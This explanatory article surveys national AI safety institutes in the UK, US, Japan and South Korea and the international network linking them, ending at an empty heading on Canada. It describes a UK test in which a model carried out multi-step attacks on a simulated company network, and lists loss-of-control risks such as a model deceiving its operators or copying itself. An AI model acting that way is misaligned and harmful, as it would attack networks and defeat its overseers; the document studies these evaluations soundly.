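# The later national AI safety institutes: France, India, Australia and others since 2024

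## November 2023 to early 2024: the first institutes and what they were for

An AI safety institute is a government body, or a body acting for a government, that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks and advises the state. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Other governments followed from 2024 onward, including Japan, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia. Some created a new organisation, while others gave the job to an existing one.

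The institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few private companies build these models, and in 2023 they also did most of the safety testing. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology objected in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. Its solution was a team of specialists inside government who could run their own tests.

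*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British and American bodies with the one Japan set up in February 2024. All three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers or overall responsibility for AI policy.

### An evaluation from start to finish

An institute's main activity is evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A British test in 2026, for example, measured how much of a cyberattack an AI model could carry out on its own. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April that year. The UK body published the results under its present name, the AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

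The test included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, while a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence across many machines, so the institute had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours.

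The testers gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack and counted the steps it completed. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Over ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and reached the end three times, which no model had done before. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

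It is harder to say how far this carries over to real networks, because the simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not be sure about well-defended ones. The model could have scored higher with a larger token budget, since its performance was still improving when the budget ran out. It also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

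The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview solved "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. By then the institute was building harder tests with active defences. Evaluations of this sort quickly become too easy, so a government that wants to keep using them needs people who can develop new ones.

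The public, developers and heads of government all receive the results. The institute published its summary of the Mythos Preview test and referred organisations to the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers may receive results before the public does. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period before its release on 22 October, and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute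 added that it remained highly uncertain.

No one who receives an evaluation has to act on it. Under the institute's 2023 founding paper, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and the institute does not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

### The British institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government had announced in April 2023 under another name. On 2 November 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent institute. The same day, the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind had agreed to work with it. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) gives the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise" from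 rapid advances in AI.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hosted the institute and planned early tests in four areas: capabilities that help people do harm, such as assistance with cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons; effects on society, including bias and manipulation; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of control, for instance through a model deceiving its operators or copying itself. The department also intended the institute to draw on the defence and national security community, arguing that some of these tests require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

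The institute was well funded by the standards of the field. The taskforce had started with £100 million, and the government promised to maintain its 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the need persisted. Araujo and colleagues list the budget as £100 million until 2030, which is less than the government's wording suggests. By October 2024 the institute employed dozens of researchers, some well known in AI safety.

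On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), Donelan's successor as technology secretary, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, as the government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

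After taking office in July 2026, Burnham dissolved the institute's host department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as Verdict reported in *The fall of DSIT*. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's new vice-chair, would also advise the prime minister's new AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

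### The American institute

The US government placed its institute inside NIST, a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Araujo and colleagues put its initial funding at $10 million for 2024–25 and its staff at around a dozen. It still recruited prominent researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, which is now a common technique. In its first year it published plans for testing models and a draft guide to preventing the misuse of powerful ones, but no full account of its own evaluations.

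On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which removed the word "safety" from its name. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre is accordingly now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

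According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre's remit is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research aimed at "harnessing" and "securing" the potential of commercial AI systems. An Associated Press report of 30 November 2026, which WSOC-TV carried as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts the centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, or roughly one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. At $10 million, the US centre's funding has barely changed since its first year, while the models it tests have become far more capable.

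### Access without legal powers

Neither of the first two institutes can compel a company to hand over a model. The British institute's research and evaluations depend on access to frontier systems, according to its founding paper. Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute.

This worked well for some time. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, in configurations unavailable to the public, and had changed its defences because of their findings. A year later it declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cited *Financial Times* reporting that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall.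 Anthropic's restriction of the model to selected American organisations cannot fully explain the decision, because the institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, which was similarly restricted. The Cabinet Office maintained that the institute still collaborated closely with Anthropic. Testing after release can still find faults, but the developer can no longer fix them before anyone uses the model.

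Araujo and colleagues argued in 2024 that official status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused might face stronger enforcement later. The Mythos 5.1 case suggests that this pressure is weaker than they supposed, at least when the company is based in another country. They also reported a worry that closeness to industry might compromise an institute's impartiality, which is a natural concern when the institute needs a company's permission to test its models.

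The lack of powers has some advantages, however. A body that makes no binding decisions can stay small, avoid much of the procedure that regulators need and keep out of some political fights. Araujo and colleagues credit the early institutes with all of these advantages. The argument was easier to make in 2024 than in October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described a delicate path for the UK institute as calls for regulation grew louder.

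### Four functions

Governments have used the label "AI safety institute" for bodies that do rather different things. Their work falls into four functions:

- **Testing models.** Staff run evaluations such as the cyberattack simulation, alone or with partners, before or after a model's release.
- **Funding or doing research.** This covers work that no single test requires, such as better methods of evaluation or studies of a whole class of risk. The British institute has studied how conversational AI persuades people and has measured how far openly downloadable models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. The latest gap was four to seven months, according to the AI Security Institute.
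- **Writing standards and guidance.** Here a body sets out how developers or users ought to behave, without forcing them to. The American centre's key practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models, which NIST lists among its news, belong to this group.
- **Enforcing law.** A body with this function can hold a company to legal duties. Neither founder has it.

The results of one function can inform another. If testers find that a model can take over a simulated network, researchers can study how it does so and guidance writers may have reason to recommend stricter controls, but only an enforcer can require the developer to adopt them. The main example of an enforcer is the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. In *The AI Safety Institute Network*, CFG distinguishes the office from the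 national institutes by its task of enforcing hard law, which they do not have.

Araujo and colleagues sort the work differently, counting research, standards and cooperation as the core functions and treating evaluation as part of all three. Their scheme shows the institutes' diplomatic role more clearly, but it makes institutes that test models themselves harder to distinguish from those that mostly discuss tests done by others. The later institutes differ a great deal in this respect.

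### Why other governments wanted their own

The British institute promised from the start to make its work available to the world, so other governments could have read its results instead of funding their own institutes.

One reason for a country to set up its own institute, rather than rely on a foreign one, was expertise. The British founding paper argues that governments can regulate AI effectively only if they understand it better than they did in 2023, and this applies to any state that buys AI systems or legislates on them. Officials need someone on staff who can judge whether to believe a developer's safety claims or another country's test results. Some of the relevant knowledge, about weapons or weaknesses in national infrastructure, is also too sensitive to share with a foreign institute.

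Diplomacy gave governments another reason to create an institute. Once the founding countries began to deal with each other through their institutes, a country without one had no obvious representative. Araujo and colleagues expected Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and the EU AI Office to represent their jurisdictions at the first meeting of the international network of institutes in November 2024, although neither was called an institute. They also noted that governments left outside the network might feel unfairly excluded.

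Tests may also need to differ between countries. A safeguard that works when a user writes in English may fail in Hindi or Korean, and an evaluation designed around British institutions may miss what another country's law forbids. Countries also have different priorities. Araujo and colleagues observed that discussion in India centred on health, education and agriculture, while France put more weight on innovation. They suggested that a second wave of institutes might combine safety with such aims.

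It was less clear whether a new body could do much testing of its own. By October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an institute or something like one, but among the British, American and Japanese bodies, only the British one had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Araujo and colleagues thought that Japan, Canada and the EU would probably rely on partnerships with the founders for frontier evaluation, given their staff, money and access to the leading companies. Such partners can adapt British tests to their own languages and laws at modest cost, but when a developer withholds a model from the British testers, they have no British results to adapt.

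## May to November 2024: the Seoul and San Francisco agreements and what joining required

The international network of institutes grew out of the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. At the summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In November, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, and several had no institute yet.

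### The Seoul texts

Most of the declaration concerns AI policy in general. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", supported the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and recognised that national rules should work together. Institutes appear in the fourth of the nine paragraphs, where the leaders supported one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or "other relevant institutions", including supervisory bodies. This wording could cover a university programme or a regulator, and it does not require any government to set up either.

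The Statement of Intent is more specific about what these institutions might do together. They could share information about the capabilities, limitations and risks of models, monitor harms and safety incidents, exchange evaluations or build them jointly, and set up common technical resources. The signatories also wanted their testing methods to be compatible. But the statement introduces the list with "may include", and qualifies the sharing of information and evaluations with "as appropriate" and "where appropriate". It sets no deadline, promises no money, and commits no signatory to founding an institute.

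The leaders mention the network only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not define a key partner or explain how a government might become one. The UK government went further in its press release of the same day, saying that the agreement had committed nations to work together to launch a network, which it expected to bring together publicly backed institutions similar to its own. The agreement's text expresses an ambition rather than a commitment, and few of the signatories had anything similar to the British institute. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, named institutes in the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore, as well as the EU's AI Office with its safety unit.

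On the day the Seoul summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department would work with other AI safety institutes "and other government-backed scientific offices" and bring them together near San Francisco later that year, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. In the department's full release, she described the network as cooperation "with our allies". Some accounts date the network's launch to this announcement, although its members did not meet as a network until November.

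### From eleven signatories to ten members

In September 2024 the U.S. Commerce and State departments named ten "initial members", according to a press release from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024). They were the Seoul signatories without Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed what each member had in place before the launch in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The table shows CSIS's findings beside the two lists.

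| Government | Signed at Seoul | Founding member | Institute or equivalent before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, US, Japan, Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | EU AI Office |
| Canada, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| France | Yes | Yes | Evaluation programme, but no institute named |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | None, and no clear plan for one |
| Kenya | No | Yes | None, and no clear plan for one |
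| Germany, Italy | Yes | No | Represented through the EU |

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) also noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that Germany and Italy were taking part only through the EU. EU membership alone does not explain this, since France is also a member and has its own seat. The American announcement gave no reason for leaving the two countries out or for adding Kenya, but Kenya's inclusion fit the members' stated aim of sharing the benefits of AI with countries at all stages of development. It also gave the network its only African member.

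France and Australia both joined the network before they had an institute. In May 2024 two French public bodies, the metrology laboratory LNE and the computing research institute Inria, announced a joint programme for evaluating general-purpose models, and CSIS thought the government might name an official institute at the Paris summit in February 2025. Australia was further behind. According to the website of Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government signed the Seoul Declaration and became a founding member of the network, and later created the institute as part of the National AI Plan. TIME reported from the launch that the network included institutes from Australia, France and Kenya, but none of the three countries had one yet.

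### The launch in San Francisco

The two American departments hosted a meeting of the members on 20 and 21 November 2024. Most attendees were technical staff. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network also joined some of the discussions, so attending did not make a government a member.

All ten members agreed a mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In it the network is "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". Its members hoped to reach a common technical understanding of the risks of AI and of the measures against them, which could then support compatible principles and practices in different countries. They chose four priority areas:

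- research on AI safety;
- best practices for testing and evaluating models;
- common approaches, for example to interpreting the results of tests;
- global inclusion and the sharing of information.

The agenda for the two days was narrower, covering synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video), the testing of foundation models and the assessment of risks from advanced AI. The members presented lessons from a first joint test on one of Meta's models. They also agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. A government could accept all six qualities without accepting any limit on the risk a model may pose. Adan and colleagues had advised the network to avoid such limits because they considered the acceptable level of risk more a question of values than of evidence.

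The only money announced at the launch was for research on synthetic content, including ways to detect it and to stop models from producing harmful material. The U.S. Department of Commerce put the total at more than $11 million:

| Donor | Pledge in US dollars |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for one fiscal year |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year |
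| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These amounts total about $11.3 million with one year of South Korea's pledge and about $16.7 million with all four, so the headline figure seems to include only one year. It also includes USAID's contribution, which was for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries generally, not just for work on synthetic content.

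Only three of the ten members pledged money, and private donors supplied more than a third of the announced total. The donors funded research that matched the network's agenda, and none of the pledges went to a common budget.

### What joining required

Governments did not have to pass a formal test to become founding members. Shortly before the launch, Adan and colleagues wrote that the network had no formally stated procedures for deciding who was eligible. They thought of it as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity".

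Kenya became a member without having signed the Seoul texts, and Germany and Italy had signed them but were not members, so signing was not the condition for joining. The members did not conclude a treaty either. In November they agreed on the mission statement and a joint statement on risk assessments, but the American government had named them as members two months earlier, so their agreement to these statements does not explain how they were chosen.

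Members did not need a dedicated institute either. In the September announcement the U.S. Department of Commerce invited experts from each member's "AI safety institute, or equivalent government-backed scientific office", and the mission statement similarly covers "government mandated offices". In practice a member needed an official body that could send people with technical knowledge. An existing agency could do this, so Australia and France could take part while still deciding what to build.

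The network charged no membership fee and set no minimum budget for members. CSIS put the typical budget of the established institutes, which were better equipped than other members, at around $10 million a year, and the British institute's at about £50 million. The network itself had so far operated without dedicated funding.

Technical capacity also varied too much among members to have been a serious requirement for joining. The established institutes had roughly 20 to 30 staff each, mostly technical, while others were still hiring or did not exist. CSIS recommended requiring a minimum of expertise and capacity from future applicants, but did not suggest applying this to the founders. It expected less established members, such as Kenya and Australia, to contribute in more specialised ways.

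The remaining explanation is selection by other governments, above all the United States, which proposed the meeting, hosted it and announced the list. In September, Raimondo described the network as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners", which is closer to a working criterion than anything in the Seoul texts. Her department said the ten members had a "shared ambition" to advance the science of AI safety. The public record does not show how the governments settled the final list. Kenya may have asked to join or been invited, and Germany and Italy may have been content with the EU's seat or may never have been offered their own.

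An informal procedure was probably good enough at this stage because members took on few duties and gained few privileges. Membership did not include access to unreleased models, which companies gave to individual institutes, mainly the British and American ones, under separate agreements. Adan and colleagues advised against extending this access to the whole network. Detailed information about a model could help others copy it, and some members might have weaker cybersecurity than the British and American institutes. Companies might also hesitate to share information with a group that included a regulator, the EU AI Office. The British and American governments could put some pressure on companies in their jurisdictions, but the network had no comparable leverage.

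### Representation, leadership and decisions

Each member takes part through a technical body rather than a foreign ministry, though the kind of body varies. The US institute belonged to a standards agency, and South Korea was placing its own in a government-funded research organisation. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is part of a university. The EU AI Office represents all EU countries, so Germany and Italy take part through it, while France also has its own seat.

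The American institute became the network's first chair. At launch, the members had yet to discuss governance, structure and how often they would meet. The network had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the work of organising meetings and passing on information, with help from other parts of their governments. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the British government took on the role of "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the role and a new name for the network. The coordinator helps shape the members' work on measuring AI systems, but the announcement mentions no power to direct other members or admit new ones.

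The members' joint decisions are not legally binding. In 2024, CSIS described the members as equals who act by consensus or opt in to particular projects. It called this the default because the Seoul texts did not cover leadership or voting. Adan and colleagues likewise found no mechanism for making members comply. Consistent with this, the network's first guidance document, which members completed in 2026, contains recommendations for outside evaluators. The EU AI Office does have powers over companies, but these come from the EU's AI Act and do not depend on the office's membership in the network.

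### Proposals for admitting new members

The word "initial" in the American announcement suggested that more members might follow, and several groups proposed rules for admitting them. Adan and colleagues wanted three tiers:

- **Core members** would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to all shared resources.
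- **Associate members** would be countries whose work on AI safety was just beginning. They could join working groups and use some of the resources, but could not vote.
- **Observers** would include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies. They would contribute to particular projects.

This would have let the network grow without giving everyone access to sensitive material, but it would have been awkward for some of the founders. On a strict reading, Australia and Kenya would have started as associates, and France's status would have depended on whether its evaluation programme counted as an equivalent body. The governments had just admitted all three on the same terms as the United Kingdom, so a vote on tiers would have meant asking them to accept a demotion.

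CSIS preferred to keep a single class of membership with a minimum standard for newcomers. It argued that members should eventually have a say in proportion to the money, staff and expertise they contributed, which would have favoured the British and American institutes. CSIS saw good reasons to expand, because risks from AI cross borders and developing countries might notice dangers that the current members had missed. But each addition would make a small group slower, and a country without expertise might take up more of the other members' time than it saved. For countries that could not meet the standard, CSIS suggested partnerships through existing organisations such as the OECD or the G20.

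Adan and colleagues worried about a different problem. If every country had to create an institute to join, many would duplicate work that others were already doing. They pointed to regional institutes as an alternative, which is in effect how Germany and Italy already take part. Temporary working groups could also include outsiders for a single project, so members could test whether cooperation worked before offering anything permanent. This might help with governments that some members regard as rivals, most obviously China.

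*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about research by the non-profit organisation The Future Society, proposes a secretariat to manage admissions and draft terms of reference. The secretariat could rotate between members, stay in one country or sit within an international organisation such as the UN or the OECD. Rotation would spread influence more evenly but make long-term work harder. A permanent host country would provide continuity but might appear to favour its own interests. An international organisation would have more legitimacy but might respond slowly to new risks. The British coordinating role is closest to the single-country option, although the government has not described it as a secretariat.

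No procedure for new members appears to have been published since then. A government that wants to join has no application form to complete or standard to meet, and presumably has to persuade the existing members. It is unclear whether one member could block an application, because the consensus CSIS described was a habit rather than a written rule.

### Membership since the launch

The known membership has not changed. The UK government listed the same ten members in December 2025, and so did UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published in July 2026 after the members had met in Seoul. A member could have been briefly absent between these lists, but there is no sign of this.

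The United States stayed in the network, although it had seemed the member most likely to leave because it had removed "safety" from its own institute's name in 2025. In early 2026 NIST published the network's areas of agreement on automated evaluations under its own name, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The British institute published the same work as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, shortly before India hosted the next AI summit.

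Germany and Italy still have no seats of their own. India is not a member either, although it has since set up an institute.

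## 2024: Japan, South Korea and Canada follow

Japan opened its AI safety institute on 14 February 2024, about three months after the British and American announcements. South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November, the month of the San Francisco meeting. Singapore named an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute. Japan placed its institute in a public agency for information technology, South Korea in a research laboratory and Canada in a ministry. The host influenced what each institute worked on, as did money and access to models.

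### Japan's institute and the ministries behind it

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Japanese institute in December 2023. It opened two months later inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on computer security and digital skills. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the founding announcement from Japan's economy ministry, lists three provisional tasks:

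- to research criteria and standards for evaluating the safety of AI;
- to examine methods of evaluation;
- to work with similar institutes abroad, such as the British and American ones.

None of these tasks required the institute to test models itself.

The IPA houses J-AISI's secretariat, but many other parts of the government have a say in the institute's work. *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), J-AISI's first annual report, lists ten ministries and agencies and five technical organisations as joint founders. The ten include the ministries of defence, foreign affairs and education, and the national police. The ministries of health, agriculture and transport joined later, bringing the number of ministries and agencies to thirteen. The Cabinet Office and the ministries agree on policy and give the institute directives, which it carries out by studying evaluation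 methods and standards. A liaison conference and a steering committee bring these bodies together.

This arrangement gave a small institute contacts across the government but also slowed it down. J-AISI described itself as a "virtual organization" whose participants had different computer systems and different rules for handling information. It found that the many layers of governance hindered quick action and that restrictions on civil servants' pay made AI specialists hard to recruit. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) repeats these complaints a year later. The institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in both January 2025 and March 2026. Its director, Akiko Murakami, also works part-time and is an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

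### The Japanese guides

The institute began with documents that companies could use. In April 2024 two ministries merged Japan's AI guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business, and the institute now helps run the group that updates them. The institute also published a comparison of the guidelines with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Japanese and American officials had started the comparison in January 2024, before the institute existed. They matched the terms and concepts in the two documents and concluded that companies could use them together. Other countries had already compared their own guidelines with the American framework, so the Japanese guidelines could now be compared with theirs through it.

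In September 2024 the institute published two guides that built on this work. The first, on evaluation perspectives, explains what developers and providers should examine when they assess an AI system. It treats fairness, privacy, security and transparency as part of safety. A revised version in March 2025 added multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text.

The second guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would to see whether its safeguards hold. For the revised version of March 2025, the institute tried the method on a prototype that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The testers wrote down what could go wrong, then devised attacks that might cause it, carried them out and reported the results. The institute published the detailed procedure and the reports from each stage so that companies could repeat the exercise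 on their own systems. The exercise revealed little about the safety of commercial models.

Many companies still lacked the expertise to turn the guides into test questions and data, so in September 2025 the institute released an open-source testing tool with a dataset. The next month, about ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements. The institute has since published guides to data quality, AI incidents and the role of a chief AI officer. Its standards team helps run the Japanese committee that contributes to international AI standards. Most of this work is for companies that build or use AI products, which fits the IPA's existing role.

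In April 2026 the Cabinet Office bluntly assessed the institute in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan to strengthen it. The institute lacked the research staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or test models itself. NEC and other contractors had built an automated testing tool that the institute released under its own name, and the National Institute of Informatics had produced a Japanese-language safety dataset that the institute shared with other countries. The institute did not check models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control a system, or for attempts to manipulate users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies. That conclusion is a little harsh, since the institute had also helped lead the network's joint tests, but it had not yet built a testing programme like Britain's.

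### Expansion and a first cyber test

The Japanese government had already decided to expand the institute. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, about as many as the British institute had. A supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen for the expansion, compared with 380 million yen in the previous year's. The roadmap in the Cabinet Office's draft has 60 staff in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028, but no date for reaching 200.

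To fill some of the posts quickly, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for one or two years. The officials would work on administration, security, international cooperation and guidelines for fields such as health and finance. Secondments are easier to arrange than new jobs, but the officials take their experience with them when they leave. The ruling party's digital policy committee also wanted the institute to pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn, and to receive a stable annual grant. The committee proposed making the Cabinet Office one of the institute's supervising ministries, which would require a change in the law.

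The safety institute planned to spend the new money on testing the safety of Japanese-language output, writing guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and preparing to test frontier models. Work on robots would go to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Within three years, the safety institute is supposed to begin evaluating whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons.

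By October 2026 the institute had tested how well AI models could develop code for cyberattacks. 日本時事新聞's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, averaged 2.80 out of 16, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute judged the ability of open-weight models "limited". The scores measure only one part of an attack, so they are not comparable with the British tests of whether a model can take over a whole network. Still, running the test was a real change from writing guides. Open-weight models were a sensible place to start, because a government can test them without the developer's permission.

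The institute has a weaker position with closed models. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and another with OpenAI in May 2026. Under the Anthropic memorandum, the two sides share information about evaluations, develop tools and benchmarks, and discuss where the technology is going. This may lead to early access, but it is not a promise to hand over models before release. The government revised its AI strategy in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July. According to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which cites The Japan Times, the government wanted to use cooperation with developers and foreign agencies to obtain the latest models earlier.

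Meanwhile the institute is building benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for generative AI in Japan. The project, JAI-Trust, has separate groups for eight subjects:

- bias;
- harm from conversations with AI;
- false information;
- risks in particular fields;
- jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards;
- leaks of information;
- AI agents;
- security.

Nearly 500 people from companies, research institutes, government and the public attended its event in May 2026. The project's breadth reflects how the institute defines safety.

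A new law could also change the institute's job. Japan's AI law of May 2025 lets the government investigate companies and give them guidance, but contains no penalties. In November 2026 a government working group considered stricter rules for AI above a certain level of performance. Providers would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could make recommendations and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reported that the institute's role was also on the group's agenda. Some members worried that the rules would burden Japanese companies if the government could not enforce them abroad.

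On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government had not yet submitted the bill to parliament. In its April plan, the Cabinet Office had already given the institute the role of providing technical support to investigations under the existing law, and the institute would probably have the same role under a stricter one.

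### South Korea's institute inside a laboratory

On 22 May 2024, during the AI Seoul Summit, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced that the government would open an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*. ETRI is a government-funded laboratory with its headquarters in Daejeon, but the institute's office is in Pangyo, in Gyeonggi Province near Seoul. That location was settled by October 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

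The institute opened on 27 November, as The Korea Times reported in *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, had attended the international network's first meeting a week earlier. More than 40 leading figures from industry and research came to the opening, including the chief technology officer of the telecoms company KT and the heads of two university AI centres. The institute also had an industry and research consortium from the start, the Republic of Korea AI Safety Consortium.

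Korea AISI's mandate is more technical than the original mandate of its Japanese counterpart. The Korean institute's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes its work as evaluating the risks of AI models and systems and researching technologies that prevent or reduce those risks. The institute also represents South Korea in dealings with institutes abroad.

The institute is also meant to help Korean companies. At the opening, Kim promised to support them in reducing risks that might hold back their "global competitiveness", according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Helping companies often fits with improving safety, because a company that wants to sell abroad has good reason to find faults in its model before a foreign customer or regulator does. The two aims could conflict if the institute found a serious fault in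 an important Korean product, because publishing the result might hurt the company that made it.

In November 2025 ETRI announced that it had led the development of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international technical specification that gives an overview of AI testing. The specification sets out tests for a system's whole life cycle, including tests of data quality, model performance and bias. ETRI called it the first key international standard for AI testing that South Korea had led. The safety institute's own share in the work is unclear, but the institute can draw on colleagues at ETRI who have already worked through these problems.

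The institute opened before South Korea had a general AI law. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that Kim told reporters he hoped parliament would pass the AI Basic Act and that it would be compatible with the EU's AI Act. The Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Article 12 allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. This legal recognition makes the institute harder to close quietly, but the article gives it no power to fine developers or demand their models.

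### Canada's institute inside a ministry

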